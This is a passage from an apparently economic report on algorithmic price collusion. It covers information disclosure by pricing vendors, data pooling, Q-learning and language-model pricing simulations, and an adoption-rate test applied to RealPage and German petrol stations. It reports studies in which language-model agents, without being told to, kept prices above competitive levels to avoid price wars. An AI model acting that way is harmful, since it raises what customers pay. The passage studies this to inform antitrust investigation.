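A good forecast can also tempt a cartel's members to cheat. If a vendor predicts that this will be the busiest week of the year, each member can see that undercutting the others would be unusually profitable. In a 1986 model by Rotemberg and Saloner, a cartel has to lower its prices in a boom to keep its members from cheating.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, show that a vendor can do better by telling its clients less. In their main model, firms sell identical products, so the firm with the lowest price takes the whole market. The vendor sees demand and decides what to reveal. Firms then set their prices, knowing that if any firm undercuts the others, the cartel will collapse permanently.

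Suppose two firms face s − p customers at price p, where s is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 120. A monopolist with no costs would charge s/2. Suppose also that each firm values next period's profit at about 55% of this period's. The cartel then cannot let its members see more than $2,500 of joint profit at stake in any period, because a firm would gain more from undercutting than it would lose from the end of collusion. When s is 100, the monopoly price of $50 brings in exactly $2,500.

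If demand (s) is 120, a monopolist would charge $60 and earn 3,600, but a cartel couldn't sustain that price because its members would gain too much by undercutting it. A vendor that always revealed the exact demand would have to recommend less than $27 in this case. Suppose the vendor instead reveals the exact demand only when s is below 80, and recommends the monopoly price, which is then between $30 and $40. When s is above 80, it says only that demand is high. The firms then expect demand to average 100, so they accept a price of $50 and none of them undercuts it.

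As a result, the price is $50 two-thirds of the time. The rest of the time it varies between $30 and $40, and it is never between $40 and $50. When demand is 90, customers pay $50, although a monopolist would charge only $45. The vendor accepts this overpricing because it hides when cheating would be most profitable. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, at every level of demand, customers pay at least as much as they would if the vendor had disclosed everything.

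They also find that a more accurate algorithm can make customers worse off when demand is linear, as in the example. But if the vendor has better information about the firms' shared costs, customers benefit, because more of any fall in costs reaches them.

A rigid high price with flexible lower ones would be a distinctive sign of collusion, but its absence would not rule collusion out. The pattern depends on the assumption that products are identical. When Sugaya and Wolitzky let products differ and keep demand linear, as in Harrington and Ortner's model, the vendor does best by disclosing everything. When products are identical and capacity is limited, the vendor may do best by hiding high demand or low demand, depending on the model's parameters. Apartments differ and buildings fill up, so the main model's prediction may not apply to rents.

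Sugaya and Wolitzky nevertheless think their account fits RealPage fairly well. RealPage had better information than its clients, gave them recommendations instead of raw data and made the recommendations laborious to override. When a property owner asked for data on particular competitors, a landlord's revenue director replied that RealPage anonymised it because of the potential for price collusion. That is a legal reason for withholding the data, and Sugaya and Wolitzky say they have no direct evidence that RealPage withheld information to discourage overrides. Their model also leaves out landlords who do not use the software, which they regard as the biggest gap between the model and the market.

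### Exchanging information without agreeing on prices

Competitors might also pool their data through a vendor and then set prices independently. In the hotel example, better information alone moves prices from $33.30 everywhere to $26.70 and $40, without changing the average. But the example is of little use for studying pooling, because it assumes the vendor can see demand, and the source of that knowledge makes no difference to the result.

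*Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing* (Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, 2026) studies the case in which rivals' data matters. Demand fluctuates differently for each seller, and the paper compares algorithms that are allowed to use a rival's data with algorithms that are not. Suppose a wedding party fills one hotel while the hotel across the road has a quiet night. Without the first hotel's data, the second charges a low price and draws some travellers away from the first. If its algorithm has data on the wedding booking, it can predict that the first hotel will be expensive and charge more.

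Sharing makes each seller's price more sensitive to its own demand and to its rivals' demand, and makes prices more correlated across sellers. Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal find that these effects are stronger when one vendor designs the algorithms than when each seller designs its own. The vendor has more reason to raise one client's price when another's goes up, because it benefits from the effect on both.

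Sharing data lowers total welfare, which counts sellers' gains as well as consumers' losses, when competitors use a common vendor, but raises it when they design their software independently. Expected consumer surplus falls further with a common vendor. A ban on using rivals' data would therefore be easier to justify where competitors share a vendor than where each runs its own software on pooled data.

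*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026), a study of software that bids on behalf of electricity batteries, separates the harm into two parts. The first is correlation between sellers' prices. When both hotels are expensive on the same night, travellers have nowhere cheaper to go. The second is a wider spread of prices over time, with the highest prices when people buy most. The paper's simplified model also produces Harrington and Ortner's effect: the more batteries one provider bids for, the more strongly the market price moves with scarcity.

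Limited capacity may reverse part of this conclusion. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026) report in the summary of *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over* that sharing occupancy data intensifies competition. Hotels that share this data can compete in each situation as it arises instead of pricing for an average night, so if both know that both are half empty, they have a strong incentive to compete for the remaining guests. They also find that collusion becomes less valuable as occupancy rises, because a nearly full hotel could not take many of its rival's guests. Harrington and Ortner's model leaves out capacity limits, which both hotels and apartment buildings have, so this objection is relevant to both main cases. It applies when firms set prices independently, and is less reassuring if the vendor that holds the occupancy data also designs everyone's prices.

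Older theory mostly leaves out whether competitors would tell a vendor the truth, because it assumes that firms commit to sharing before they know what they would have to reveal. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) summarises the older results for firms that compete on price. In a market with two firms, each does best to reveal its own demand and conceal its own costs, whatever the other does. If that is right, hotels could have good independent reasons to share booking data, and the sharing alone would be weak evidence that they had fixed prices.

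Dai and Merotto assume that firms can lie to the vendor. Every hotel wants its rivals to charge more, so it will report whatever leads them to do so. If hotels report costs, those with low costs will pretend to have high costs so that rivals raise their prices. Low-cost hotels also gain the most from lying because they earn more on each extra guest. Under these conditions, no vendor can get useful reports, however it designs the exchange.

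Reports about demand are more promising. A busy hotel gains more than a quiet one when its rivals charge more, so the vendor can let a report of strong demand lead to higher prices at rival hotels. To stop quiet hotels from falsely reporting strong demand, the vendor offers them information in return for honesty. If every hotel says it is quiet, the vendor sometimes tells them so, which helps them set their own prices. Dai and Merotto show that this can work only if the weakest possible demand is far enough below the average, because otherwise even the quietest hotel would rather lie.

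Misreporting is less of a concern with RealPage's nightly feed of lease records, which gave landlords little opportunity to invent a report, than with its telephone surveys. A leasing office can give a caller misleading answers about occupancy, and in Dai and Merotto's model it often would. Automatic access to clients' records solves that problem, so a vendor with a direct data feed could support an exchange of information that a trade association with a questionnaire could not.

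### What to look for in a real market

| What may be happening | What the models predict | What else could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor runs a price-fixing agreement | Clients' average price is above the competitive benchmark and rises with the adoption rate | Landlords adopt the software first in places where rents are already rising |
| The vendor works for itself | The average price is at the benchmark, but the gap between strong and weak demand is too wide | Better forecasting also widens the gap, though by less |
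| Competitors share data but price independently | One seller's price responds to events that affect only its rival | Managers telephone each other or watch each other's websites |
| A cartel's vendor hides high demand | One rigid high price, with flexible prices only when demand is weak | Managers rarely change prices, or a price cap applies |

The best way to tell a price-fixing agreement from a vendor working for itself is to compare average prices, since both can produce the same response to demand. Investigators can often do this across markets with different adoption rates before they see any code. To measure the response to demand, they would probably need the algorithm itself, so they could change its inputs and record the prices it recommends.

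The evidence about RealPage does not match any one model well. When demand is weak, a vendor working for itself should recommend deeper price cuts than competitors would make. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite a study by Calder-Wang and Kim in which adopting the software was associated with sharply lower rents during the financial crisis and modestly higher rents in other years. This roughly fits Harrington and Ortner's prediction, although Sugaya and Wolitzky interpret it as support for their own model. But the government describes a hard floor and other guardrails that limited price cuts, and RealPage advertised that its software helped landlords "avoid the race to the bottom in down markets." These rules would make rents rigid in a slump, whereas Sugaya and Wolitzky expect rigidity in a boom. The crisis also came more than a decade before some of the rules in the complaint, so the software may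 have worked differently in the two periods.

An investigator also needs data from both weak and strong periods. In the hotel example, an investigator who examined only busy nights would find the fee-maximising vendor charging $43.30 where competitors would charge $40, an apparent overcharge of about 8%. On quiet nights, the same vendor would charge about 12% less than competitors would.

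## Whether learning agents coordinate through shared data without being told to

In the last section's models, the vendor knows what its algorithm does. Pricing software can also learn by trial and error, and might then arrive at high prices nobody planned. Researchers have simulated this many times since 2020, in four different set-ups, and people often cite results from one as evidence about another.

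| Set-up | What the sellers have in common | Closest real case |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agents | Public prices only | Petrol stations that buy different software and watch each other's signs |
| Copies of one algorithm | The same code, though each copy learns from its own client's sales | LRO, if it used only public data and the client's own |
| Agents trained on pooled data | The training data, though each seller runs its own model | Landlords who each build a model from a shared lease database |
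| One model for several rivals | The model, and usually the data too | AIRM |

Almost all the simulations use either separate agents or copies of one algorithm. Most of those cited as evidence about separate agents run the same algorithm on both sides, so we cannot use them to distinguish the two set-ups. The set-up closest to the RealPage case, in which a single model sets prices for competitors, is the least studied.

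### Q-learning and the test for punishment

Much of the concern about learning software goes back to an experiment that Calvano and colleagues published in 2020. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated it 1,024 times. Two firms with similar products each choose one of 15 prices in each round. The competitive price is about $1.47, and a monopolist would charge about $1.92.

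Each firm uses Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the two firms could have charged last round and a column for every price it could charge now. Each entry estimates the total future profit from charging that price in that situation, with later profits counting for less. After each round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

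New entry = 0.85 × old entry + 0.15 × (this round's profit + 0.95 × highest entry in the next row)

If the old entry is 6.40, the round's profit is 0.32, and the highest entry in the next row is 6.50, the new entry is about 6.41. At first the program often picks prices at random to fill in the table. It gradually stops experimenting and charges whichever price has the highest entry. In the repeated experiment, prices ended up at about $1.77, two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

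Calvano and colleagues then forced one firm to cut its price for a single round. The rival cut its price too, and both firms soon returned to their old prices. The researchers interpreted this as the kind of punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable in tacit collusion. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same pattern in nearly every pair, and the forced cut lost money in 92% of them.

They then ran further tests, which suggest that punishment is the wrong explanation. When they forced a firm to *raise* its price, the rival usually responded with the same price cut. In 89% of pairs, every possible starting point led back to the same final prices, so a return after a price cut is weak evidence of a deliberate response. They also paired the trained programs with a scripted rival that kept its price high until the program undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Within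 four rounds, 77% of the programs had undercut it.

Undercutting remained profitable despite the response. A firm using the best plan against the trained rival, which could involve several price changes, would have earned 17.5% more on average. The programs had stopped experimenting before they found that plan. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) likewise finds that Q-learning firms never learn the value of undercutting their rivals.

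High prices also depended on the two programs having trained together. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different runs and switched off learning, the average price fell from two-thirds of the way to the monopoly level to about 13% of the way. A firm that bought one of these programs already trained could not expect it to coordinate with a program it hadn't trained with.

In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) randomly assigned Q-learning sellers either to keep the same competitor throughout or to change competitors regularly. Keeping the same competitor raised profits by 27% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. The effect appeared even when sellers couldn't see each other's prices and so couldn't punish a price cut.

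One possible explanation is that the two sellers' estimates become linked. If one tries a high price while the other's price is also high, both do well, and each raises its estimate of how good its own price is. Arslan and colleagues made predictions from this explanation before testing it, and only about half came out in the right direction, so the explanation remains uncertain. Their results still matter to investigators, because a search for punishment alone would miss high prices of this kind. A check for profitable price changes would catch most of them. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews regret tests based on this idea.

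### Language models as price setters

A language model starts with some knowledge of competition because its training text includes business advice and economics textbooks. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had such models set prices against each other without telling them to collude, and prices rose above the competitive level. Instructions that repeated the importance of long-term profit led to higher prices than other, equally innocent wording, and to profits close to a monopolist's. The models' written reasoning suggested that they kept prices up partly to avoid a price war.

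*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of market as Calvano and colleagues. Each seller was a copy of an open DeepSeek model and saw up to 100 rounds of past prices, along with its own sales and profits. When two copies were told to value future profit, their prices settled at $1.80, 22% above the competitive price, in about 195 rounds. Two copies told to consider only the current round charged the competitive price.

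The experiment also varied the number of sellers. Keppo and colleagues compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers. But in their demand formula, the competitive price falls as sellers join, to about $1.37 with three, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. The last column below uses the competitive price for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price | Above the competitive price for that many sellers |
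|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

With three sellers, $2.00 is the price a monopolist owning all three would charge. With five, the sellers never settled on a stable price, but even the lowest final price was well above the competitive benchmark. More competitors seem to weaken coordination, though by less than the paper suggests.

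People also coordinate more when their software encourages it. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) asked participants to build pricing rules on a dashboard like those that online sellers use. The rules then competed in pairs for 50 rounds. Some participants saw a warning about price wars, some could ask a language model for advice, and some could choose from ready-made strategies. Most of these features raised prices, mainly because participants set higher starting prices and chose more lenient rules. Prices were highest when the dashboard offered a ready-made rule that copied the rival's last move. Language models with reasoning abilities charged more than people did in the same game.

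No participant in that experiment had a rival's nonpublic data. A vendor that tells its clients to avoid a "race to the bottom", as RealPage did, could raise prices through the advice alone.

### How a shared mistake raises prices

The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. Many firms use a simpler method, estimating a demand curve from past prices and sales and then charging the price that maximises profit on that curve. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) shows that this method can also produce high prices, without punishment or communication, if each firm's model leaves out its competitors' prices.

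Two hotels face the demand from the last section. Each sells 100 − 2p + P rooms, where p is its own price and P is the other hotel's. The competitive price is $33.30 and the cartel price is $50.

1. For ten nights, both hotels try random prices around $25, typically $2 higher or lower. Their experiments are unrelated, so each hotel's records correctly show that it loses two rooms for every dollar it adds.
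2. Each hotel's software calculates that $31.25 would be most profitable, and both raise their prices on the same night.
3. At that price, each model predicts sales of 62.5 rooms, but each hotel sells 68.75, because the other has become more expensive too. The model doesn't include the other hotel's price, so when the software updates its estimate, customers appear less sensitive to price than before.
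4. Both hotels therefore raise their prices again. This makes their price histories more alike, which makes the mistake bigger.

| Night after the experiments | Estimated rooms lost per extra dollar | Price at both hotels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | $31.25 |
| 2 | 1.53 | $37.11 |
| 3 | 1.20 | $43.82 |
| 4 | 1.08 | $47.19 |
| 5 | 1.05 | $48.36 |

If the hotels always changed their prices by the same amount, each would lose only one room for every dollar of increase, because its own increase would lose it two rooms and its rival's would bring one back. A cartel would use that demand curve to set its price. The software uses it by accident, and the price approaches $50.

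The final price depends on where the hotels start. If both start between the competitive and cartel prices, say at $40, and experiment only a little, they stay near $40. Starting below the competitive price leads to the highest final price, because the hotels then raise their prices a long way together. Baek and colleagues prove that prices end up too high whenever the firms start with fairly similar prices on the same side of the competitive level. With two firms, this condition covers at least a quarter of all possible starting points. More experimentation weakens the effect, because each firm then makes more price changes that are unrelated to its rival's.

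They also tested the idea on a simulated Boston rental market, using census data and demand estimates from Calder-Wang and Kim's study of apartment pricing software. It had 801 rentals, each priced by a separate firm, and 920 types of household. A cartel of all the landlords would have charged about 25% more than the competitive rents. Rents rose above the competitive level for most starting points, and the increase was smallest when landlords began close to that level. Rents were already above the competitive level after five rounds of pricing, and most of the increase came within 50.

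The simulation shows that the mistake can survive in a market with many different products, but it can't show that Boston renters are overpaying. Baek and colleagues set landlords' costs so that actual rents would count as competitive, which leaves out any overcharge already in those rents. Every rental in the simulation also produced new information about demand each round, while a real apartment may be rented only once a year.

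It is also unclear whether firms would keep making the mistake of ignoring competitors' prices. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, compare sellers that ignore these prices with sellers that account for them. When all sellers ignore them, prices can settle at almost any level. Near-cartel prices appear mainly when all sellers experiment in the same way, and prices cluster around the competitive level when one seller experiments much more than the others. Sellers that account for competitors' prices earn more than those that don't, so the only stable outcome is for all sellers to account for them, and prices are then competitive.

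According to *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026), sellers' price experiments can lead to prices above the competitive level if they move together, while unrelated experiments lead back to it. Wu and Zeevi consider it unlikely that sellers would experiment in the same way without explicit coordination. That is a good argument about independent sellers, but a common vendor could easily give all its clients the same schedule of experiments, even changing their prices on the same days.

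### Pooled training data and a single model

Training on the same data can make competitors' errors similar even when each runs its own model. Suppose two landlords each use a model that overestimates what a renter will pay in one case out of five. If the errors are independent, both landlords overprice the same renter only one time in 25, so the renter can usually find something cheaper. If the models make identical errors, both landlords overprice the same renter one time in five.

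*Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) analyses this in a theoretical model where firms charge each customer a different price. In this model, customers are worse off when the firms' predictions are more closely correlated. As customers become more sensitive to price, firms also have more reason to accept less accurate predictions in exchange for coordination. It is therefore less safe to assume that shared errors are a technical fault the vendor would want to fix.

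Retraining can make the problem worse when a single model advises both competitors. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) studies two sellers that follow the same language model's recommendations, where the vendor retrains the model on both sellers' results. Suppose each seller earns 3 if both charge a high price and 2 if both charge a low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 3.5 and the other 1.5. A seller choosing alone should charge the low price, whatever the other charges.

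Suppose the model recommends each price half the time. If its recommendations to the two sellers are unrelated, the high price earns 2.25 on average and the low price earns 2.75, so retraining favours the low price. If the recommendations match 80% of the time, the high price earns 2.70 and the low price 2.30, so retraining favours the high price. This switch happens once recommendations match more than two-thirds of the time. Like the hotels' software, retraining attributes profits to a seller's own high price when they partly come from its rival's.

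Cao and Hu find that prices always end up competitive if the model's recommendations are too inconsistent. Above a certain level of consistency, prices can settle at either a competitive or a high level, depending on which way the model leaned at the start. Retraining less often, on larger batches of data, makes a model that leans towards high prices more likely to keep doing so. Firms usually want consistent recommendations, and frequent retraining is expensive, so ordinary business decisions could lead to high prices.

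This result is theoretical and assumes only two prices and sellers that always comply. *Learning to Charge More* describes a related result for Q-learning: two players that share one table learn to cooperate under certain starting conditions. Neither result shows that a real vendor's model has done the same.

### Experiments that change what competitors can see

A direct test would hold the market and algorithm constant and change only whether competitors pooled their nonpublic data, or only whether they shared a vendor. None of the experiments here does this. In 2024, *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* listed the effect of knowing competitors' past prices as an open question. The closest experiments since then have varied that knowledge.

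When Keppo and colleagues hid the competitor's past prices from one of their two language models, the price fell from 22% above the competitive level to 7% above it. They regard this result, which comes from ten runs, as support for the theory behind the Department of Justice's case against RealPage. That seems too strong, because the hidden information was an ordinary price history that sellers in many markets can see for themselves. The change also left the sellers with unequal information, which might have caused the fall. There was no comparison in which neither seller could see the other's prices.

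When Arslan and colleagues hid prices from both sellers, the benefit of keeping the same competitor lasted longer. By the end of training, that benefit was 52% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits when prices were hidden, and roughly zero when they were visible. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) also reports that learning agents charged high prices despite a restricted view of competitors' prices. Hiding data weakened coordination in one experiment but did not prevent high prices in two others, so its effect probably depends on the algorithm.

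### Objections to the simulations

The programs in the repeated Q-learning experiment trained for two million rounds, which would take about 228 years for a shop that changed its price every hour. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the matches between programs that hadn't trained together suggest that the coordination wouldn't carry over to a new competitor. Training time is less of an obstacle for other methods. Language models settled on high prices in about 200 rounds, and the simulated Boston landlords needed far fewer. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that agents using another learning method, which adjusts a pricing rule directly instead of filling in a table, begin to raise prices as soon as they are allowed to.

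The markets are also very simple. Dorner argued in 2021 that simple algorithms succeed in such markets because they don't face the problems that learning systems meet in practice. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso allowed 200 prices instead of 15, with the same amount of training, prices fell from 64% of the way to the monopoly level to 23%. The Boston simulation partly answers the objection because it has hundreds of different products. But more realism can also reverse the result. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), sellers also bid for advertising, and learning agents sometimes charge less than the competitive price, presumably because they stop bidding up each other's advertising costs.

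Coordination can break down when the algorithms differ. When Keppo and colleagues had a language model compete against a Q-learning program, prices were only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. Some algorithms don't coordinate even with copies of themselves. Baek and colleagues note that *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2024) proves this for a family of methods that gradually favour whichever prices have earned the most.

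This is a good reason to doubt that unrelated pricing programs will often collude by accident, but it is much weaker for a shared vendor, because landlords who license the same product have the same algorithm and face the same neighbours for years. Dorner similarly concluded that it was probably too early to change the law for self-learning algorithms, but that a centralised algorithm serving several competitors might already justify legislation.

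### What pooling itself adds

Better forecasts are the most harmless product of pooled data and may even lower prices. In the hotel example, prices rose because neither model included the other hotel's price. A vendor with both hotels' records could include it and correctly estimate that each hotel loses two rooms for every dollar it raises its price. If the vendor then priced for each hotel separately, the result should be close to competitive, as it is for Wu and Zeevi's better-informed sellers.

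Pooling data can also give competitors the same errors, but so can sharing code, using the same language model or running experiments on the same days. The evidence doesn't show that pooled data is necessary for this, or how large the effect would be in a real market.

The greater danger is that the vendor starts to maximise its clients' joint profit without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the two hotels charge the competitive price and the vendor is considering recommending $5 more. If it tests the increase at one hotel, that hotel earns about $50 less per night, and the vendor drops the idea. If it tests the increase at both, each earns about $142 more per night, and the increase looks like an improvement.

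Pooled results make the second test easy to run, and a vendor could choose it simply because it uses more data. An investigator should therefore find out how the vendor decides which version of its model is better, and whether those comparisons hold competing clients' prices fixed.

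## Testing whether prices rise as more competitors adopt the software

Before a court orders disclosure, an investigator usually can't see how a vendor chooses between versions of its model, but prices and some information about who uses the software are often public. *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington, 2024) proposes a test that uses little else. The average price that adopters charge should rise as more firms sign up if competitors agreed to adopt the software, and stay the same if each firm decided independently.

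### Why an agreement makes price depend on adoption

Take the hotels from the earlier model, where each hotel sells a − b·p + d·P rooms, the average of a is μ and costs are zero. Now let only a share θ of them use the vendor's algorithm, so θ is the adoption rate. Adopters charge m on average. The other hotels can't see changes in demand, so they all charge a single price, n. The average price in the market is P = θm + (1 − θ)n, and each hotel without the software does best by charging

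n = (μ + dP) / 2b

Suppose the adopters have an agreement, so the vendor maximises their joint profit. A hotel that raises its price by a dollar on its own loses b customers. If all the adopters raise their prices together, each loses only b − dθ, because the others' increases send some customers back. The loss shrinks as more hotels join, so the most profitable price for the group rises:

m = (μ + d(1 − θ)n) / 2(b − dθ)

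Solving the two equations together gives

m = 2bμ / [2b(2b − d(1 + θ)) + d²θ(1 − θ)]

Without an agreement, the vendor maximises its fee instead, and the earlier result still holds when only some hotels adopt. In Harrington and Ortner's version of the model, choosing an average price of m reduces the highest possible fee by

b(μ − (2b − d)m)² / (2b − d(1 − θ))²

This loss is zero when m is the competitive average, μ/(2b − d). The adoption rate changes how much the vendor would lose by choosing a different average, but not which average is best.

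The table uses the same numbers as before: b = 2, d = 1 and μ = 100.

| Adoption rate | Adopters' average, no agreement | Adopters' average, with an agreement | The same, if the vendor sets prices first | Non-adopters' price, with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | $33.30 | $33.30 | $33.30 | $33.30 |
| A quarter | $33.30 | $35.80 | $36.40 | $33.50 |
| Half | $33.30 | $39.00 | $40.00 | $34.10 |
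| Three quarters | $33.30 | $43.50 | $44.40 | $35.40 |
| All | $33.30 | $50.00 | $50.00 | – |

In Harrington's paper, the vendor and the hotels without the software choose their prices at the same time, which gives a price of $39 at half adoption. Harrington and Ortner let the vendor move first. A vendor running a cartel would then charge $40, because it knows the other hotels will partly match its increase. The timing makes little difference to the test.

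The cartel's price rises by about $2.40 as adoption goes from zero to a quarter of the market, and by about $6.50 as the last quarter adopts. An investigator who studies only markets with low adoption could therefore easily miss a cartel.

Harrington considers two alternatives: testing whether non-adopters' prices rise with adoption, and testing whether adopters charge more than non-adopters. An agreement should produce both patterns, but these tests are less reliable. Non-adopters may take time to notice that their rivals have become more expensive, and they then raise their own prices much less. Comparing the two groups can mislead if firms with low costs are more likely to buy the software, since this could hide the markup.

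With a different demand curve, the average price without an agreement might not exactly equal the competitive price, but Harrington sees no reason for it to change systematically as more competitors adopt the software. If only some adopters have an agreement, he expects the average price to rise less with adoption. That rise would be evidence of an agreement, but wouldn't show which adopters were part of it.

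### How to run the test

The investigator first has to decide who competes with whom, because the adoption rate is the share of those competitors using the software. For apartments, it is the share of units, rather than landlords, priced by the same vendor. If the market is too wide, it will include distant buildings that don't compete with the others and distort the adoption rate, so it is worth repeating the test with wider and narrower boundaries.

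The test also needs a date for each adoption. A landlord may sign a contract in January, connect its records in March and receive its first recommended rent in May. May is the best date to use, since the algorithm can't affect the landlord's rents before then. But the vendor may take longer to respond to having another client. RealPage, for example, retrained AIRM's models only three or four times a year. The test should therefore allow for a delay between a change in adoption and a change in price.

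This test only works if the adoption rate varies, either between markets or over time. The best comparison is between similar markets where adoption differs for reasons unrelated to price. Harrington suggests that a vendor with few staff might install its software in one place before another, or that connecting the software to existing systems might be more expensive for some firms. Differences in running costs are more troublesome because, if expensive hotels adopt first, the average price among adopters starts high and falls as cheaper hotels join, which could hide an agreement. Comparing each hotel with itself over time removes the effect of any differences between hotels that don't change.

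The hardest problem is that firms may adopt the software because demand is rising. If landlords in a booming city buy it to keep up with the market, adoption and rents will rise together even if the software has no effect on rents. Local employment and vacancy data help account for demand, but the investigator needs something that changed adoption without changing local demand. One possibility is a national property manager that signs a contract for all its buildings at once. A decision made in Dallas would then raise adoption in Denver. This works only if the manager didn't choose the software with booming cities like Denver in mind, so the investigator should check whether rents there were already growing unusually fast.

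With these data, the basic regression covers adopters only, from the date each began using the software:

Price of property i in month t = β × adoption rate in its market + local demand and costs + property effect + month effect + error

The property effect controls for permanent differences between buildings, and the month effect for anything that moves prices in all markets at once. Without an agreement, β should be close to zero. In the hotel example, an agreement would raise the price by $11 as adoption among competitors went from half to all.

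The sample also has to include weak and strong demand in the right proportions. Even without an agreement, the recommended price on busy nights rises from $40 at half adoption to $43.30 at full adoption, so prices from busy nights alone would look like evidence of a cartel. Harrington suggests comparing demand in the sample with demand in the vendor's training data, and thinks a year of petrol prices would usually be representative.

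### What happened at German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, which since 2013 have had to report every price change to a government unit as it happens. Their data cover about 16,000 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. They measured each station's margin as the pump price minus value added tax and the wholesale price at the nearest refinery or storage area.

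The researchers had no public list of stations that used pricing software, so they inferred adoption from prices. In an earlier draft with the same title, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) measured how often each station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to a rival. For each measure, they used a statistical test to find the week when the station's behaviour changed most sharply. If at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter.

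About 30% of stations met this definition, and most of the changes came in mid-2017, when trade publications reported that the software had become widely available in Germany. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the paper, report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that the version the journal accepted used four measures. That version replaced the size of price changes with responses to crude oil prices and local weather, which reduced the share of adopters to about 20%.

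Inferring adoption in this way risks mistaking a change in competition for a software purchase. A station that starts responding to its neighbour within minutes may have bought software, or its owner may have decided to compete differently. Using several measures makes this mistake less likely, and weather seems a particularly good addition because it has little to do with rivalry. The method also misses stations that bought software before 2016, since their behaviour wouldn't have changed during the study. Assad and colleagues think this would make the estimated effect too small.

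Stations may adopt the software for reasons connected to their own margins, so Assad and colleagues used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether a given station would. A brand's headquarters can subsidise new technology and train staff, so its decision affects a station's adoption without depending on that station's manager or local demand. When Mobil introduced contactless payment in 1997, for example, station owners had to buy pumps costing up to $17,000, and the company gave them back $1,000 per pump. However, headquarters might also change its pricing policy when it buys the software, and the estimate would then include the effect of that policy. Using the availability of fast internet instead produced similar, somewhat larger estimates.

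The 2021 draft reports these changes in margins, with postcodes as markets:

| Market | Who adopted | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| One station | That station | No significant change |
| Several stations | The station in question | Up 0.9 cents a litre |
| Two stations | One | No change |
| Two stations | Both | Up 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38% |

The comparison with isolated stations is the most persuasive evidence. If the software raised margins simply by forecasting demand or wholesale costs better, it should have raised margins at isolated stations too, but their highest prices fell. Where both stations in a two-station market adopted the software, pump prices rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank.

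The estimated effect has changed between versions of the paper. The average increase for adopters was about 9% in the 2021 version and about 15% in the accepted one. For markets where both stations adopted, a 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues estimated an increase of 28%. Clark and Ershov give almost 40% for markets with two or three stations, while the Marketing Science Institute's summary of a talk by Ershov (MSI 2024) gives 30%. All of these estimates show an increase, but they vary too much for any one of them to be a sound basis for calculating damages.

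Margins didn't begin to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Over the same period, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, while their responses to price increases didn't change in the same way. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Assad and colleagues conclude that the algorithms learned that undercutting is unprofitable because the rival always follows.

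This is plausible, although the Q-learning experiments show that a quick price cut in response to a rival isn't necessarily a punishment. An agreement to fix prices would explain the delay less well, since a vendor organising a cartel wouldn't need to wait a year. The German results look more like tacit collusion, and Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software companies or petrol brands.

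Harrington nevertheless treats the study as a demonstration of the test, though it fits only loosely because the researchers couldn't see which vendor each station used. Two neighbouring adopters may have bought competing products. Harrington writes that software from the Danish company a2i Systems was widely adopted in Germany, but a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active there, contrary to a trade magazine's report. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities find out which stations use which vendor. Until someone does, the study is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition but weak evidence about the effect of sharing a vendor.

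Markets with two stations are also a poor setting for Harrington's test, as he acknowledges, because a lone adopter has no other adopter to coordinate with. In markets with three stations, the test can compare prices when two have adopted with prices when all three have. A 2023 version of the German study found that margins in markets with two or three stations rose only if all of them adopted. The hotel model would predict some increase once two of three had agreed. But petrol differs little between stations, so one station outside the agreement may be enough to keep prices down.

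### What researchers have found since

There is still little direct evidence from real markets. Eschenbaum's July 2026 battery study cites mainly the German petrol study and Calder-Wang and Kim's apartment study. A 2023 draft of the apartment study reported that rents were higher where more buildings used pricing software, including in buildings that didn't use it. Harrington predicts this pattern when there is an agreement, but his test can't show whether the landlords agreed.

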